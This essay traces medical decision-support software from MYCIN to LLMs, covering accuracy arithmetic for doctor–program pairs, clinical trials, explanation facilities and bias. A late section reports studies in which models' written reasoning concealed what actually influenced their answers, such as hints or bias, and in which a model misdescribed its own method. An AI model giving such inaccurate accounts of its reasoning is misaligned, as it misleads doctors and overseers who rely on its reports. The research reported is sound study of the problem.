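James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, argued that nobody could settle in advance what computers would be good at. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), he first considered whether computers make decisions at all. In a narrow sense, deciding is just picking an option, as a coin toss does. In a broad sense, it includes looking for options and weighing them. His example of the broad sense was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which eventually beat a champion. The program looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and adjusted the formula as it played more games.

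Moor considered two objections to the idea that a computer program can make decisions. The first is that the program isn't conscious, but people also make many decisions without being conscious of them, as when a driver in heavy traffic is thinking about something else. The second is that people choose to use the program and give it its role, but that concerns its power to decide, which is distinct from its ability. Voters give a president the power to make certain decisions, and the president still makes them.

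Whether a computer decides well is a matter of evidence, and Moor named two kinds: its record of right and wrong decisions, and the reasons it can give for them. The record is enough to judge a person who bets on horses, because a horse either wins or loses. A professor's grades have no such clear standard, so a critic has to look at the reasons for each one. Medicine is often in between. In Moor's example, MYCIN, experts disagree about the correct antibiotic, so the program's record can never be entirely clear, but a doctor can examine the rules behind a recommendation. Moor thought a good enough record would justify trust even if nobody understood the program's inner workings, just as patients trust doctors without examining their brains.

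Moor therefore replied to Weizenbaum that a computer may be an outsider to human life but can still be competent if it has the right information. A visiting physician may treat the members of a remote tribe better than anyone in it, and a computer can be good at choosing antibiotics without ever having had an infection. Moor also found the word "bases" ambiguous. If Weizenbaum meant a computer's internal operations, it was unclear why a patient should object to them. If he meant the reasons a computer could offer, nobody could know beforehand that they would always be bad.

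Moor then rejected three rules that sound like common sense:

- *Computers should never make decisions that people want to make.* If a computer's diagnoses and treatments saved many more lives, the patients' interest would outweigh the doctors' wish to decide.
- *Computers should never make decisions that people make better.* Some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth some loss of quality.
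- *Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override.* Suppose that computers drove cars far more safely than people did, and that accidents soared whenever a passenger took over. Then it would be better to prevent passengers from taking over.

The last example is an early version of the problem doctors who use AI now face. But it is a thought experiment, and it assumes the key fact, that human intervention makes the results worse.

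Moor argued that computers should never choose our basic goals and values or their order of priority, because people need these to judge everything else, including computers. He thought this would restrict computers very little, since people rarely change their basic values. People would also remain responsible for checking how a computer's competence had been demonstrated and why it was better to use one in a given situation.

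This line between values and competence is hard to draw in medicine. A recent paper, *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that people cannot keep value judgments for themselves, because values are intertwined with the decisions a computer makes. MYCIN is good evidence of this. The extra weight that its burn rule gave *Pseudomonas* was partly a judgment about how much to fear a missed infection. When the judges in the 1979 study split over adding a second drug to penicillin, they were partly weighing that fear against the harm of an extra drug. An LLM makes such judgments whenever it recommends one treatment over another, although nobody wrote them down. Moor's rule can still apply to the broad aims of treatment, but it cannot separate the doctor's part of a prescription from the machine's.

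### The standard view

By the mid-1980s, people in medicine were asking narrower questions. Randolph Miller, a physician who had helped build INTERNIST-1, worked with a philosopher and a lawyer on *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs in Clinical Medicine* (Miller, Schaffner and Meisel, 1985), which discussed who should use medical programs, in what situations and how. They concluded that there were few if any definitive answers yet. They also asked whether programs could communicate well enough to prevent harmful misunderstandings, a reasonable worry about software that could process only the terms in its own vocabulary.

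F. T. de Dombal had led the work on the Leeds program for abdominal pain. His paper *Ethical considerations concerning computers in medicine in the 1980s* (1987) grouped the ethical problems of such software under the four principles that medical ethicists commonly use: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (the patient's right to decide) and justice (fairness between patients).

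The principles can conflict when a hospital considers a diagnostic program. If patients do better with the program, beneficence favours using it soon, while non-maleficence favours waiting for more tests. Autonomy might require the doctor to tell patients about the program and let them refuse it. Justice is a concern if the program works best for patients like those in the records it learned from, as might happen if the records came from one city. The principles do not settle whose judgment should prevail when the doctor and the program disagree.

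In a 1990 essay called "Diagnosis Without Doctors", James Mazoué argued that a person could collect information about a patient and a computer could make the diagnosis. Mazoué's reasons were that human diagnosis is prone to many kinds of error and that collecting the information is a separate task from interpreting it. People usually spoke of computer-assisted diagnosis, but Mazoué suggested that it might be time for "human-assisted computer diagnosis".

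Miller replied by defending what he and Mazoué both called the "standard view", that programs may be useful aids but cannot replace human diagnosticians. He argued that diagnosis involves more than matching a list of findings to a disease, and requires broad knowledge of people as well as diseases. He also argued that the programs of 1990 were not good enough to justify Mazoué's optimism.

Goodman, Cushman and Miller (2014) later set out Miller's position more fully in a textbook chapter, *Ethics in Biomedical and Health Informatics*. They held that software should not be allowed to overrule a human decision. They argued that human thinking is better suited than machine intelligence to the complex task of diagnosis, that the clinician who looks after a patient knows the patient's situation and can judge it with compassion, and that the state licenses clinicians but not algorithms. They also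 said that clinicians must learn what a program can and cannot do, and must not give up their own judgment when they use it. Until the programs improve, they thought hospitals should use them only where a knowledgeable clinician can immediately override faulty advice.

These reasons differ in kind. Licensing is a legal requirement that legislators can change, and some authorities have begun to let software issue certain prescriptions. Compassion is a reason for a person to talk to the patient, but a compassionate doctor could still pass on a computer's diagnosis. Goodman and colleagues point out that a doctor has to tell a patient about cancer or HIV in a way the patient can understand, and offer comfort and hope. Mazoué could have agreed with this. Only the claim that people are better at diagnosis directly supports giving the doctor the last word on the diagnosis, and that claim could become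 false. The chapter acknowledges that people might not always be better, and that researchers must keep testing whether they are.

Miller had the stronger argument in 1990. Three years earlier, Schwartz and colleagues had explained why no program could yet serve as a reliable consultant across medicine. In a system built on rules like MYCIN's, a new rule may interfere with existing ones in unexpected ways, and the problem gets worse as the system covers more of medicine. Programs that compared a patient with stored descriptions of diseases, as INTERNIST-1 did, could not follow an illness as it developed, recognise how one disease changes the signs of another, or take account of earlier treatment.

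Miller's point that diagnosis is a process is less decisive. It weakens Mazoué's division of labour, because doctors choose what to ask or test next according to the diseases they already suspect. But MYCIN also chose each question according to the conclusion it was testing. If collecting and interpreting information belong together, a machine might do both, and current assistants can ask follow-up questions.

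### When a doctor improves on the machine

Goodman and colleagues give the standard view's test of progress, which is whether the same clinicians perform better with a program than without it. This test was sensible when programs were clearly weaker than doctors. Once a program is better than the doctor, it also makes sense to compare the doctor using the program with the program alone.

Suppose a program gives the right answer in 90 of 100 cases, and a doctor sees its answer before deciding. The doctor accepts 72 of the 90 right answers and rejects the other 18. The doctor also corrects 4 of the 10 wrong answers, so the final decision is right in 76 cases. If the doctor alone would have been right in 70, the program has helped the doctor and passes the standard view's test. But the decision would have been right in 90 cases if the doctor had accepted the program's answer every time.

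The general condition takes one line of algebra. Let *a* be the program's accuracy, *k* the share of its right answers that the doctor keeps, and *c* the share of its wrong answers that the doctor corrects. The pair's accuracy is

*ak* + (1 − *a*)*c*.

This is greater than *a* only if

(1 − *a*)*c* > *a*(1 − *k*).

The left side is the share of all cases in which the doctor catches an error, and the right side is the share in which the doctor rejects good advice. The doctor must catch errors more often than they reject good advice. In the example, the doctor catches 4 errors and rejects good advice 18 times. Even a doctor who caught all ten errors would get only 82 cases right if they still rejected a fifth of the good advice.

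As a program improves, it makes fewer errors for the doctor to catch and gives more good advice that the doctor might reject. The table shows how much of the good advice a doctor can reject before the two together do worse than the program alone.

| Program's accuracy | Limit if the doctor corrects 40% of errors | Limit if the doctor corrects every error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 100% |
| 70% | 17% | 43% |
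| 80% | 10% | 25% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 11% |
| 95% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

A doctor can improve on a program that is right half the time by rejecting its bad advice more often than its good advice. If the program is right 99% of the time, a doctor who corrects 40% of its errors but rejects more than about one in 250 of its good answers will do worse than the program alone.

A doctor can still be valuable beside a better program. If the doctor in the example is right in 70% of cases and the two make unrelated mistakes, both will be wrong in only 3 cases out of 100. A pair that always knew whose answer to trust would get the other 97 right, but it is hard to know when to disagree. Some mistakes are also more serious than others. The doctor gives up 18 right answers to correct 4 wrong ones, which would be justified if the corrected errors were, on average, more than four and a half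 times as harmful as the new ones. A doctor who let small errors pass and overruled only dangerous advice might improve patients' health while getting slightly fewer cases right.

### Trials of the old programs

In the best-known test of the early programs on their own, Berner and colleagues in 1994 compared DXplain, QMR, ILIAD (from the University of Utah) and Meditel (a commercial program) on 105 difficult cases. Each program produced a list of possible diagnoses, which included the correct one in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. On average, the lists contained only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses that a panel of experts thought relevant. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not considered and, on reflection, found relevant.

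At that level of accuracy, doctors could easily meet the standard view's demand. Suppose we count each program's list as a single answer, which overstates the programs' accuracy. A doctor who corrected 40% of a program's errors could then have rejected 37% of the weakest program's good advice, or 16% of the strongest's, before doing worse than the program. The suggestions that the experts had missed also show how such a program could help even someone who knew more medicine than it contained.

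In *Enhancement of Clinicians' Diagnostic Reasoning by Computer-Based Consultation* (1999), Friedman, Elstein and colleagues tested whether diagnostic programs improved clinicians' diagnoses. They recruited 216 people, divided equally among medical students, residents and faculty physicians. Each worked through nine written cases from a set of 36, first alone and then with one of two programs, QMR or ILIAD. Participants listed the correct diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before using the program and 45.4% afterwards. Students improved more than doctors.

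The trial applied the standard view's test almost exactly, comparing the same clinicians with and without a program, and the programs passed. The gain was about six cases in a hundred, which is small for the effort of typing in a patient's findings. Some of it may have come from thinking about the case a second time, because everyone answered unaided first. The trial did not make the harder comparison with a program working alone, since few people in 1999 would have proposed leaving the diagnosis to QMR.

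### Trials of doctors with LLMs

The results look different when the program is an LLM. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases either with GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, or with only the usual reference sources. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

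The model hardly helped the doctors by the standard view's test, and the pairs scored 16 points lower than the model alone. The second comparison was somewhat unfair to the doctors. The researchers gave the model the full text of each case with carefully written instructions, while the doctors decided for themselves what to ask it, and many had little practice. Some of the gap therefore reflects how the doctors questioned the model, and only the rest reflects good advice they saw and rejected. The arithmetic above covers only the advice they saw.

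Doctors did better with GPT-4 when the task was choosing what to do next for a patient. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025), 92 physicians worked through five cases that called for decisions about treatment and further care. Those with GPT-4 scored 43% and those without it about 36%, though those with GPT-4 spent roughly two minutes longer on each case. The model alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it, so there was no sign that adding a doctor improved on the model. The standard view would expect doctors to contribute most to choices like these, which depend on weighing risks and a patient's wishes.

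Similar results turn up outside medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI in many fields. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Combining the two tended to help when people were stronger than the AI and to hurt when the AI was stronger. One would expect this from the table above. The person has to judge when the AI is wrong, and someone who is worse at the task will often be worse at that too.

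GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models are stronger. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) tested Dr. CaBot, an LLM that can search more than a million summaries of medical research while it works on a case. The cases came from the case conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which an invited expert reasons through a difficult case from Massachusetts General Hospital. Five internal medicine physicians read the expert's discussion and CaBot's discussion of 31 cases without knowing which was which. They identified the source correctly 16 times in 62. In the 22 cases they also scored, they rated CaBot's discussion higher than the expert's for its diagnoses, its justification of them, its citations and how well it engaged a learner.

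Not all of those ratings concern accuracy. A reader can find an argument well written and well referenced even when its conclusion is wrong, which is one reason to test whether doctors can tell good advice from bad. Other researchers have done this by planting wrong answers. Buckley and colleagues accept that doctors gain little from receiving only a model's final diagnosis, and suggest that they might gain more if they could see and question its reasoning, as they would with a colleague. This is plausible, but their study did not test it, because no doctor in it used CaBot to diagnose or treat anyone.

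As models improve, it matters more whether they help doctors tell good advice from bad, because doctors who keep rejecting good advice at the same rate lose more by doing so. It would help most if doctors got better at recognising the cases a model gets wrong, but it is not obvious that they can when its mistakes are rare and its explanations fluent.

### From written cases to real patients

Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases, which leave out much of what doctors do, because someone has already talked to the patient, chosen the tests and decided what was worth writing down. Mazoué considered this work separable, but Miller did not.

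Buckley and colleagues' results give some support to each of them. They divided 377 of the journal's cases into events, such as an examination or a test result, and gave these to LLMs one at a time. After the first event, OpenAI's o3 model included the correct diagnosis on its list in 27% of cases. By the fifth event, its accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points, so the information that doctors had gathered accounted for much of the model's success. In another test, the researchers removed important normal findings, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes, which a patient would never volunteer and a doctor has to look for. This reduced the accuracy of the models' first choice by only 2% to 3%, so they did not depend much on that part of the doctor's work.

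The team also gave CaBot referral letters for 72 patients whose own doctors had been unable to diagnose them and who had been sent to a US research network for undiagnosed diseases. CaBot named the specific diagnosis or gene in 46 cases and ranked it first in 35. These figures overstate its diagnostic ability, because some of the letters already mentioned the diagnosis. In a group of 26 letters that did not, CaBot named it in 8 cases and ranked it first in 6. The answers used for scoring were also uncertain, since for 46 of the 72 patients they were only the network's best hypothesis after reading the records. Eight in 26 is still impressive for patients whom many doctors had failed to diagnose, but it is far below the scores on published cases.

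Case conferences favour rare diseases and unusual forms of common ones, while family doctors mostly see ordinary complaints. A model's accuracy on one kind of patient is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, and the same is true of a doctor's ability to catch its errors. A doctor who knows the patient may also have information the model was not given, which could make overruling it much more worthwhile in a clinic than in an experiment where both have read the same written case. Experiments with written cases therefore probably understate what doctors add, though they may also overstate it, because the doctors have time to think and no other patients waiting.

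*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports one of the largest studies with real patients. It compared clinicians who had an LLM-based assistant with clinicians who did not, over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by the company Penda Health in Kenya. The assistant checked the clinician's notes and decisions in the background and interrupted only when it found a potentially serious problem. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with the assistant. Slightly fewer of their patients reported not feeling better afterwards (3.8% against 4.3%), but that difference may be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the assistant used, took part in the study and had an interest in the result.

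The design of that assistant matches a 1987 suggestion by Schwartz and colleagues. They thought it far easier for a program to check a physician's plan than to create one, and saw checking as an early practical use for programs that were not yet good consultants. The clinician decides first and receives advice only about probable mistakes, so there is less good advice to reject and less temptation to accept a ready-made answer. The study found that clinicians did better with the assistant than without it, but it had no group in which the model made the decisions, so it cannot show whether they also did better than the model alone.

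The strongest evidence from routine care comes from a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, which used AI that reads images, not an LLM. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results, covering about 106,000 women, in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists using the software detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. The software group also had 12% fewer cancers discovered between screenings, which are cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly, but this difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results from the same trial showed that radiologists did 44% fewer readings with the software.

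This outcome is much better than the LLM experiments would suggest, perhaps partly because of how the trial divided the work. The software determined how much human attention each mammogram received, and the radiologists decided whether to call the woman back, rather than simply agreeing or disagreeing with an answer they were shown. Moor would have counted the software's part as a decision, but it did not break the standard view's rule against overruling a clinician, since no clinician had yet looked at the images. As in Kenya, there was no group in which the machine worked alone, so the trial supports pairing radiologists with AI over relying on radiologists only. To test whether the radiologists add anything to the software, a trial would have to let some women go without a human reader.

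## Explanations of the machine's advice

A doctor improves on a good program only by recognising when it is wrong. MYCIN's builders expected explanations to help with this, and the doctors they surveyed in 1980 ranked the ability to explain above every other feature. MYCIN could display the rule behind any question it asked and the chain of goals that the rule served. Critics who worked on similar programs soon objected that a doctor could see a rule in full without learning why anyone believed it. LLMs raise a different problem, because they will produce fluent reasons for almost any answer, and experiments have found that these reasons often leave out what influenced the answer.

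### The WHY and HOW commands

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a sample exchange with MYCIN that starts at the program's fifteenth question. MYCIN is trying to identify a bacterium from a blood culture and asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the user types WHY instead of answering.

The program first restates the user's "why" as a full question, because the word alone could mean several things. Here it becomes a question about why it matters where the patient caught the infection. The program then displays its immediate goal, to determine the organism's category, or broad family. Next it lists the conditions already established: the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, or able to grow with or without oxygen. The remaining condition is that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. If that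 is true, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is *Pseudomonas*. The explanation ends with the rule's number, 37.

If the user types WHY again, the program moves up one level and shows why it needs the category, which Rule 3 uses to identify the organism. The program has already recorded that the sample came from a normally sterile site. If the organism also resembles known members of its family in certain properties, the rule gives strong evidence (0.9) for each matching member. A user who kept typing WHY would eventually reach the top goal.

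HOW works in the other direction. Each line on the screen has a number, so the user can type HOW 1.3 to ask how the program established that the organism is facultative. The program reports that rule 27 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic, and that it accepted facultative. If the user types HOW 1.1, about the Gram stain, the program answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question. This shows doctors which premises are only as reliable as the information they entered.

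To explain its advice, the program keeps a record called the history tree. For every goal, the tree lists the questions the program asked, the rules it tried, and whether each rule succeeded or failed. The program moves up the tree to answer a WHY question and down it to answer a HOW question.

After a consultation, users could also type questions in simple English, and the answers could reveal steps they had not seen. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives an example in which the user had said that a patient was not a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. From this answer the program concluded with complete certainty that the patient's immune system was not suppressed, and from that, again with complete certainty, that the patient had not received steroids, without ever asking about them. Only a doctor who thought to ask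 afterwards whether the program had considered steroids could trace the conclusion back to question 23 and correct it if it was wrong.

The group wrote every MYCIN rule using a library of 60 basic functions, each with a template for translating it into English. The program used these templates to translate the rule it was running, so the text on the screen always matched that rule.

### Why the builders expected doctors to trust it

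MYCIN's explanations began as a tool for its programmers. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, another chapter of the 1984 book, Shortliffe added a command called RULE to help find errors. It displayed the current rule in Lisp, the language the group used for MYCIN. At a weekly meeting the group realised that an English version of the rule would partly justify the program's question to a doctor. In 1973 G. A. Gorry, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that experts could use and improve such a program only if it gave reasons in terms a physician could understand. Randall Davis, who had joined the Stanford group, then turned RULE into the WHY command and added a HOW command.

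The group eventually listed five purposes for explanation: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. In *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (1977), Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote that explanations make a program more credible and let non-expert users learn from it. They reasoned that doctors who had followed the program's steps through several test cases and found them sensible would be more likely to trust it on new ones. Doctors also answer for what happens to their patients, so they need to understand the advice they act on, and sometimes need persuading that it is right.

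This is plausible, but the group had no controlled test of it. They called the need for explanation "immediately intuitive" and cited the later survey as confirmation, but that survey recorded what doctors wanted from programs that most of them had never used. Nobody compared doctors who had the WHY and HOW commands with doctors who received only the advice. The blinded study of 1979 did not test the effect of explanations either, since its judges saw only the prescriptions.

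Such a test would have needed wrong advice as well as right advice, because a convincing explanation can persuade a doctor to drop doubts about an incorrect prescription as well as a correct one.

### What a rule leaves out

Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975 and was soon puzzled by one of its simplest rules, which said not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalled knowing what all the words meant but not understanding why the rule was correct. The drug settles in growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth, and people regard black teeth as a harm. The program contained only the rule's condition and conclusion, not the reasoning that connects them, so a user who typed WHY would see the rule again.

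The missing steps matter most in unusual cases. Suppose a child has a dangerous infection and tetracycline is the only effective drug available. A doctor who knows that the rule against giving children tetracycline exists to prevent stained teeth will give it, but one who knows only the rule cannot tell whether the drug might stain the child's teeth or kill the child.

Clancey encountered this problem while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. Students needed the reasons behind the rules more than specialists did, and they also needed to learn how an expert plans a diagnosis. MYCIN could explain little of either. For example, some rules checked the patient's age before alcoholism so that the program would not ask whether a small child drinks, but the program did not record this reason. When several rules bore on the same goal, MYCIN tried them in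 numerical order. The rules were numbered in the order people had entered them, so one question often came before another because someone had entered its rule earlier.

Clancey saw no natural place to stop explaining a rule, so he did not conclude that every rule needed a complete explanation. The tetracycline chain, for example, soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Doctors often could not justify rules they believed and followed, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. He thought an explanation satisfies people when it connects to something they already understand. To show this, he wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the story of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels, multiplies and causes symptoms. The rule linking alcoholism to the pneumococcus became an account of how organisms from the mouth and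 throat reach the lungs of a patient whose defences are weak.

A satisfying explanation can be false. Medical students long learned that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. This explanation led them to the right conclusion, even though biological research has discredited it.

### Programs that could state causes

Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, tackled the same gap at MIT. He began with a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its poisonous one. In the spring of 1979 he had medical students and fellows use the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. The program could explain how it calculated something, but not why it recommended a temporary reduction in dose. When a user asked about this, Swartout explained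 that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

The programmer who wrote that step knew the reason for it, but the program worked without it. Swartout compared this to baking a cake successfully without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. When a user asked why the program was asking for the calcium level in the blood, it replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. The reply was accurate, but it didn't tell a doctor what calcium had to do with the drug.

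Swartout rejected the obvious remedy of storing a written explanation beside each piece of code, because people can change the code and the text separately, and the program may then do one thing and display a reason for another. Instead, he built XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advice program. He gave it a model of causes, in which low potassium and digitalis each make the heart more prone to a dangerous change of rhythm. He also gave it general principles, such as reducing a drug's dose if something about the patient can cause the same danger as the drug. XPLAIN combined the two to produce the dosing steps and recorded how it derived each one. When a user asked why the new program had asked for the potassium level, it could describe the shared danger and say that it would reduce the dose if potassium was low. If the user then asked about calcium, it gave a shorter answer that pointed out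 the similarity.

Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, tried to fit causal explanations to the user's expertise. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10, and the builders scored every concept for complexity and importance. In one example, an overactive parathyroid gland leads to kidney stones through a chain of changes in bone, blood and urine. The program told a user at level 3 that the gland caused too much calcium in the blood, which caused the stones. It told a user at level 6 about the bone cells involved as well. Calcium in the blood was too elementary a concept for level 6, but the program still included it because of its importance score.

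The prototype also treated reasoning from cause to effect differently from reasoning from effect to cause. Breakdown of a fetus's red blood cells almost always raises the level of bilirubin in the fluid around it. A high bilirubin level is weaker evidence of that breakdown because, as the program explained, the mother's blood may have entered the fluid after an injury or an earlier test. For a doctor deciding whether to accept advice, the circumstances in which it would be wrong may be the most valuable thing an explanation can contain. Wallis and Shortliffe did not test whether doctors judged advice better with these explanations.

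### A rule that depended on race

Some of MYCIN's rules had a simpler kind of justification, including rule 280, the fungal meningitis rule that mentions race. It applies when no organism was visible on the stain, the patient is not a compromised host, a test for the fungus *Cryptococcus* has not come back positive, and the patient has been to a region where another fungus, *Coccidioides*, is common. If the patient is also black, Asian or Indian, the program adds evidence of 0.5 against *Cryptococcus*.

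The −0.5 weight based on race could change a diagnosis. Suppose other rules support *Cryptococcus* at 0.6. Under MYCIN's later formula for conflicting evidence, the total becomes (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, roughly the level below which the program stops treating a conclusion as known. The total would stay at 0.6 for a white patient with identical findings.

The justification and journal article that Yu attached to the rule have several weaknesses. The justification is that dark-skinned people, especially Filipinos, are more susceptible to meningitis caused by *Coccidioides*. The rule uses this claim about one fungus as evidence against another. It also includes Indian patients, whom the justification does not mention. The article, judging by its title, is about treating the infection with the drug miconazole, which makes it an odd source for a claim about race. The observation may still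 be partly right, since the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention lists black and Filipino people among those at higher risk of severe *Coccidioides* infection, but that does not establish how much of the difference comes from ancestry and how much from exposure or access to care.

Showing users the rule did not guarantee that anyone would object to it. In one of the Stanford group's demonstration sessions, the user calls up rule 280, reads it and moves on to a question about pneumonia. But anyone who did object could have rerun the old cases without the rule's condition on race and seen exactly what changed.

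An LLM has no written rule, like rule 280, that a user can inspect. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions, five times each. Some questions invited discredited beliefs, such as that black patients have thicker skin or need a separate formula for kidney function. Every model repeated such a belief at least once, and the models sometimes gave different answers when asked the same question again.

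In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real. They wrote each case in 32 versions that differed only in how they described the patient's social identity, including one with no description. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers. They more often directed patients described as black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often as doctors considered justified. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as rich.

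This method finds problems that reading rules might miss. It would have been useful for MYCIN too, because several harmless-looking rules can combine badly. But it reveals only a pattern, such as how much the word "homeless" changes the advice, and not its cause. Developers can retrain the model or instruct it to ignore race, but neither step removes an identifiable cause, so they have to run the test again.

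### Explaining each answer or validating the whole program

If an explanation is hard to get, a doctor might rely on the program's record instead. Szolovits and Pauker described this choice in 1979. They distinguished a doctor's acceptance of a program in general from acceptance of its advice about one patient, especially when that advice contradicts the doctor's intuition. They thought a doctor would accept advice about one patient only through a dialogue, by asking the program specific questions and having it justify its conclusions. Alternatively, the community of medical experts could test and validate the program, after which its recommendations might need no further justification.

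Szolovits and Pauker accepted that validation was technically simpler but considered it less desirable. A doctor who can tell reasonable suggestions from unreasonable ones makes the programmer's task manageable, because the program can stick to a narrow problem while the doctor fits its advice to the rest of the patient's situation. If the program misses the point completely, the doctor ignores it. This argument depends on the user recognising bad advice, and they worried that nurses and patients might not.

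They thought a program that could explain its advice still needed testing, and they proposed a sequence of trials, from typical cases to a controlled trial with patients. A revised program would have to handle correctly every case that an earlier version had handled correctly.

The case for validation has since grown stronger. Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, pointed out that doctors have long prescribed drugs without knowing how they work, because trials showed that they were effective. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argued that existing explanation methods could not reliably justify individual decisions and that thorough validation was a better safeguard. Moor had taken a similar view in 1979.

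The comparison with drugs is persuasive for a program that does one thing and stays the same, but a general assistant does many things and changes over time. Even if a fixed program has been correct 95% of the time, a doctor can't tell from that record whether its advice is wrong for a particular patient. An explanation could help if it is accurate and doctors can use it to catch mistakes. In the United States, whether a doctor can review the basis of a program's advice also helps determine whether the regulator oversees the program.

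### Does an LLM's stated reasoning match what it did?

MYCIN's explanations were English translations of the rules it had run. An LLM has no such rules to translate, and it generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text. Reasons given after an answer cannot have produced that answer. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, but may omit other influences. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it reflects what led to the answer.

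In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. They then looked only at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the rest, the reasoning gave other grounds for the answer. The reasoning mentioned the hint less often on harder questions.

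Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The test is still useful because ordinary medical questions are full of hints, such as when a doctor types "I think this is a migraine" before describing the symptoms. If the model agrees and justifies its view from the symptoms alone, the doctor may mistake a repetition of their own guess for an independent second opinion.

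Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, altered individual facts in medical questions, such as a symptom or a test result, and measured how much each change affected the model's answer. They then compared the facts that affected the answer with those the explanation presented as important. Some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer. On a separate set of questions about social stereotypes, they found explanations that concealed the influence of bias. This is a serious obstacle to finding an equivalent of rule 280 by asking the model for its reasons, since race could affect the advice without appearing in the explanation.

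Researchers can also look inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model answered "visual disturbances", a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not name pre-eclampsia, but the researchers found internal activity that represented it. When they suppressed this activity, the model proposed a different symptom. The LLM thus had something like MYCIN's chain from question to goal, and its own explanation matched that chain.

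In another test, the model's explanation did not match its internal steps. The model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Reading a model's internal steps directly would avoid this problem, but the team said its methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

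MYCIN could accurately show a doctor which rule it had used, but not why the rule was medically sound. An LLM can usually give a medical justification for its recommendation, often including the causes that Clancey and Swartout wanted in explanations, but there is no assurance that the justification is the reason it made the recommendation. That uncertainty matters a great deal to someone investigating why a model treats two groups of patients differently, but less to a doctor with one patient, who can check whether the argument holds.

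### Do explanations help doctors reject wrong advice?

Even a sound argument helps only if doctors become better at telling good advice from bad, and overall accuracy may not show whether they do. In the earlier example, the program was right in 90 cases out of 100 and the doctor's final decision in 76. Suppose explanations make the doctor trust the program more whether it is right or wrong, so that the doctor accepts 90% of the good advice instead of 80% and corrects only 20% of the errors instead of 40%. The doctor is now right in 81 + 2 = 83 cases, seven more than before, but catches half as many of the program's mistakes. A useful experiment therefore has to report the results for right and wrong advice separately.

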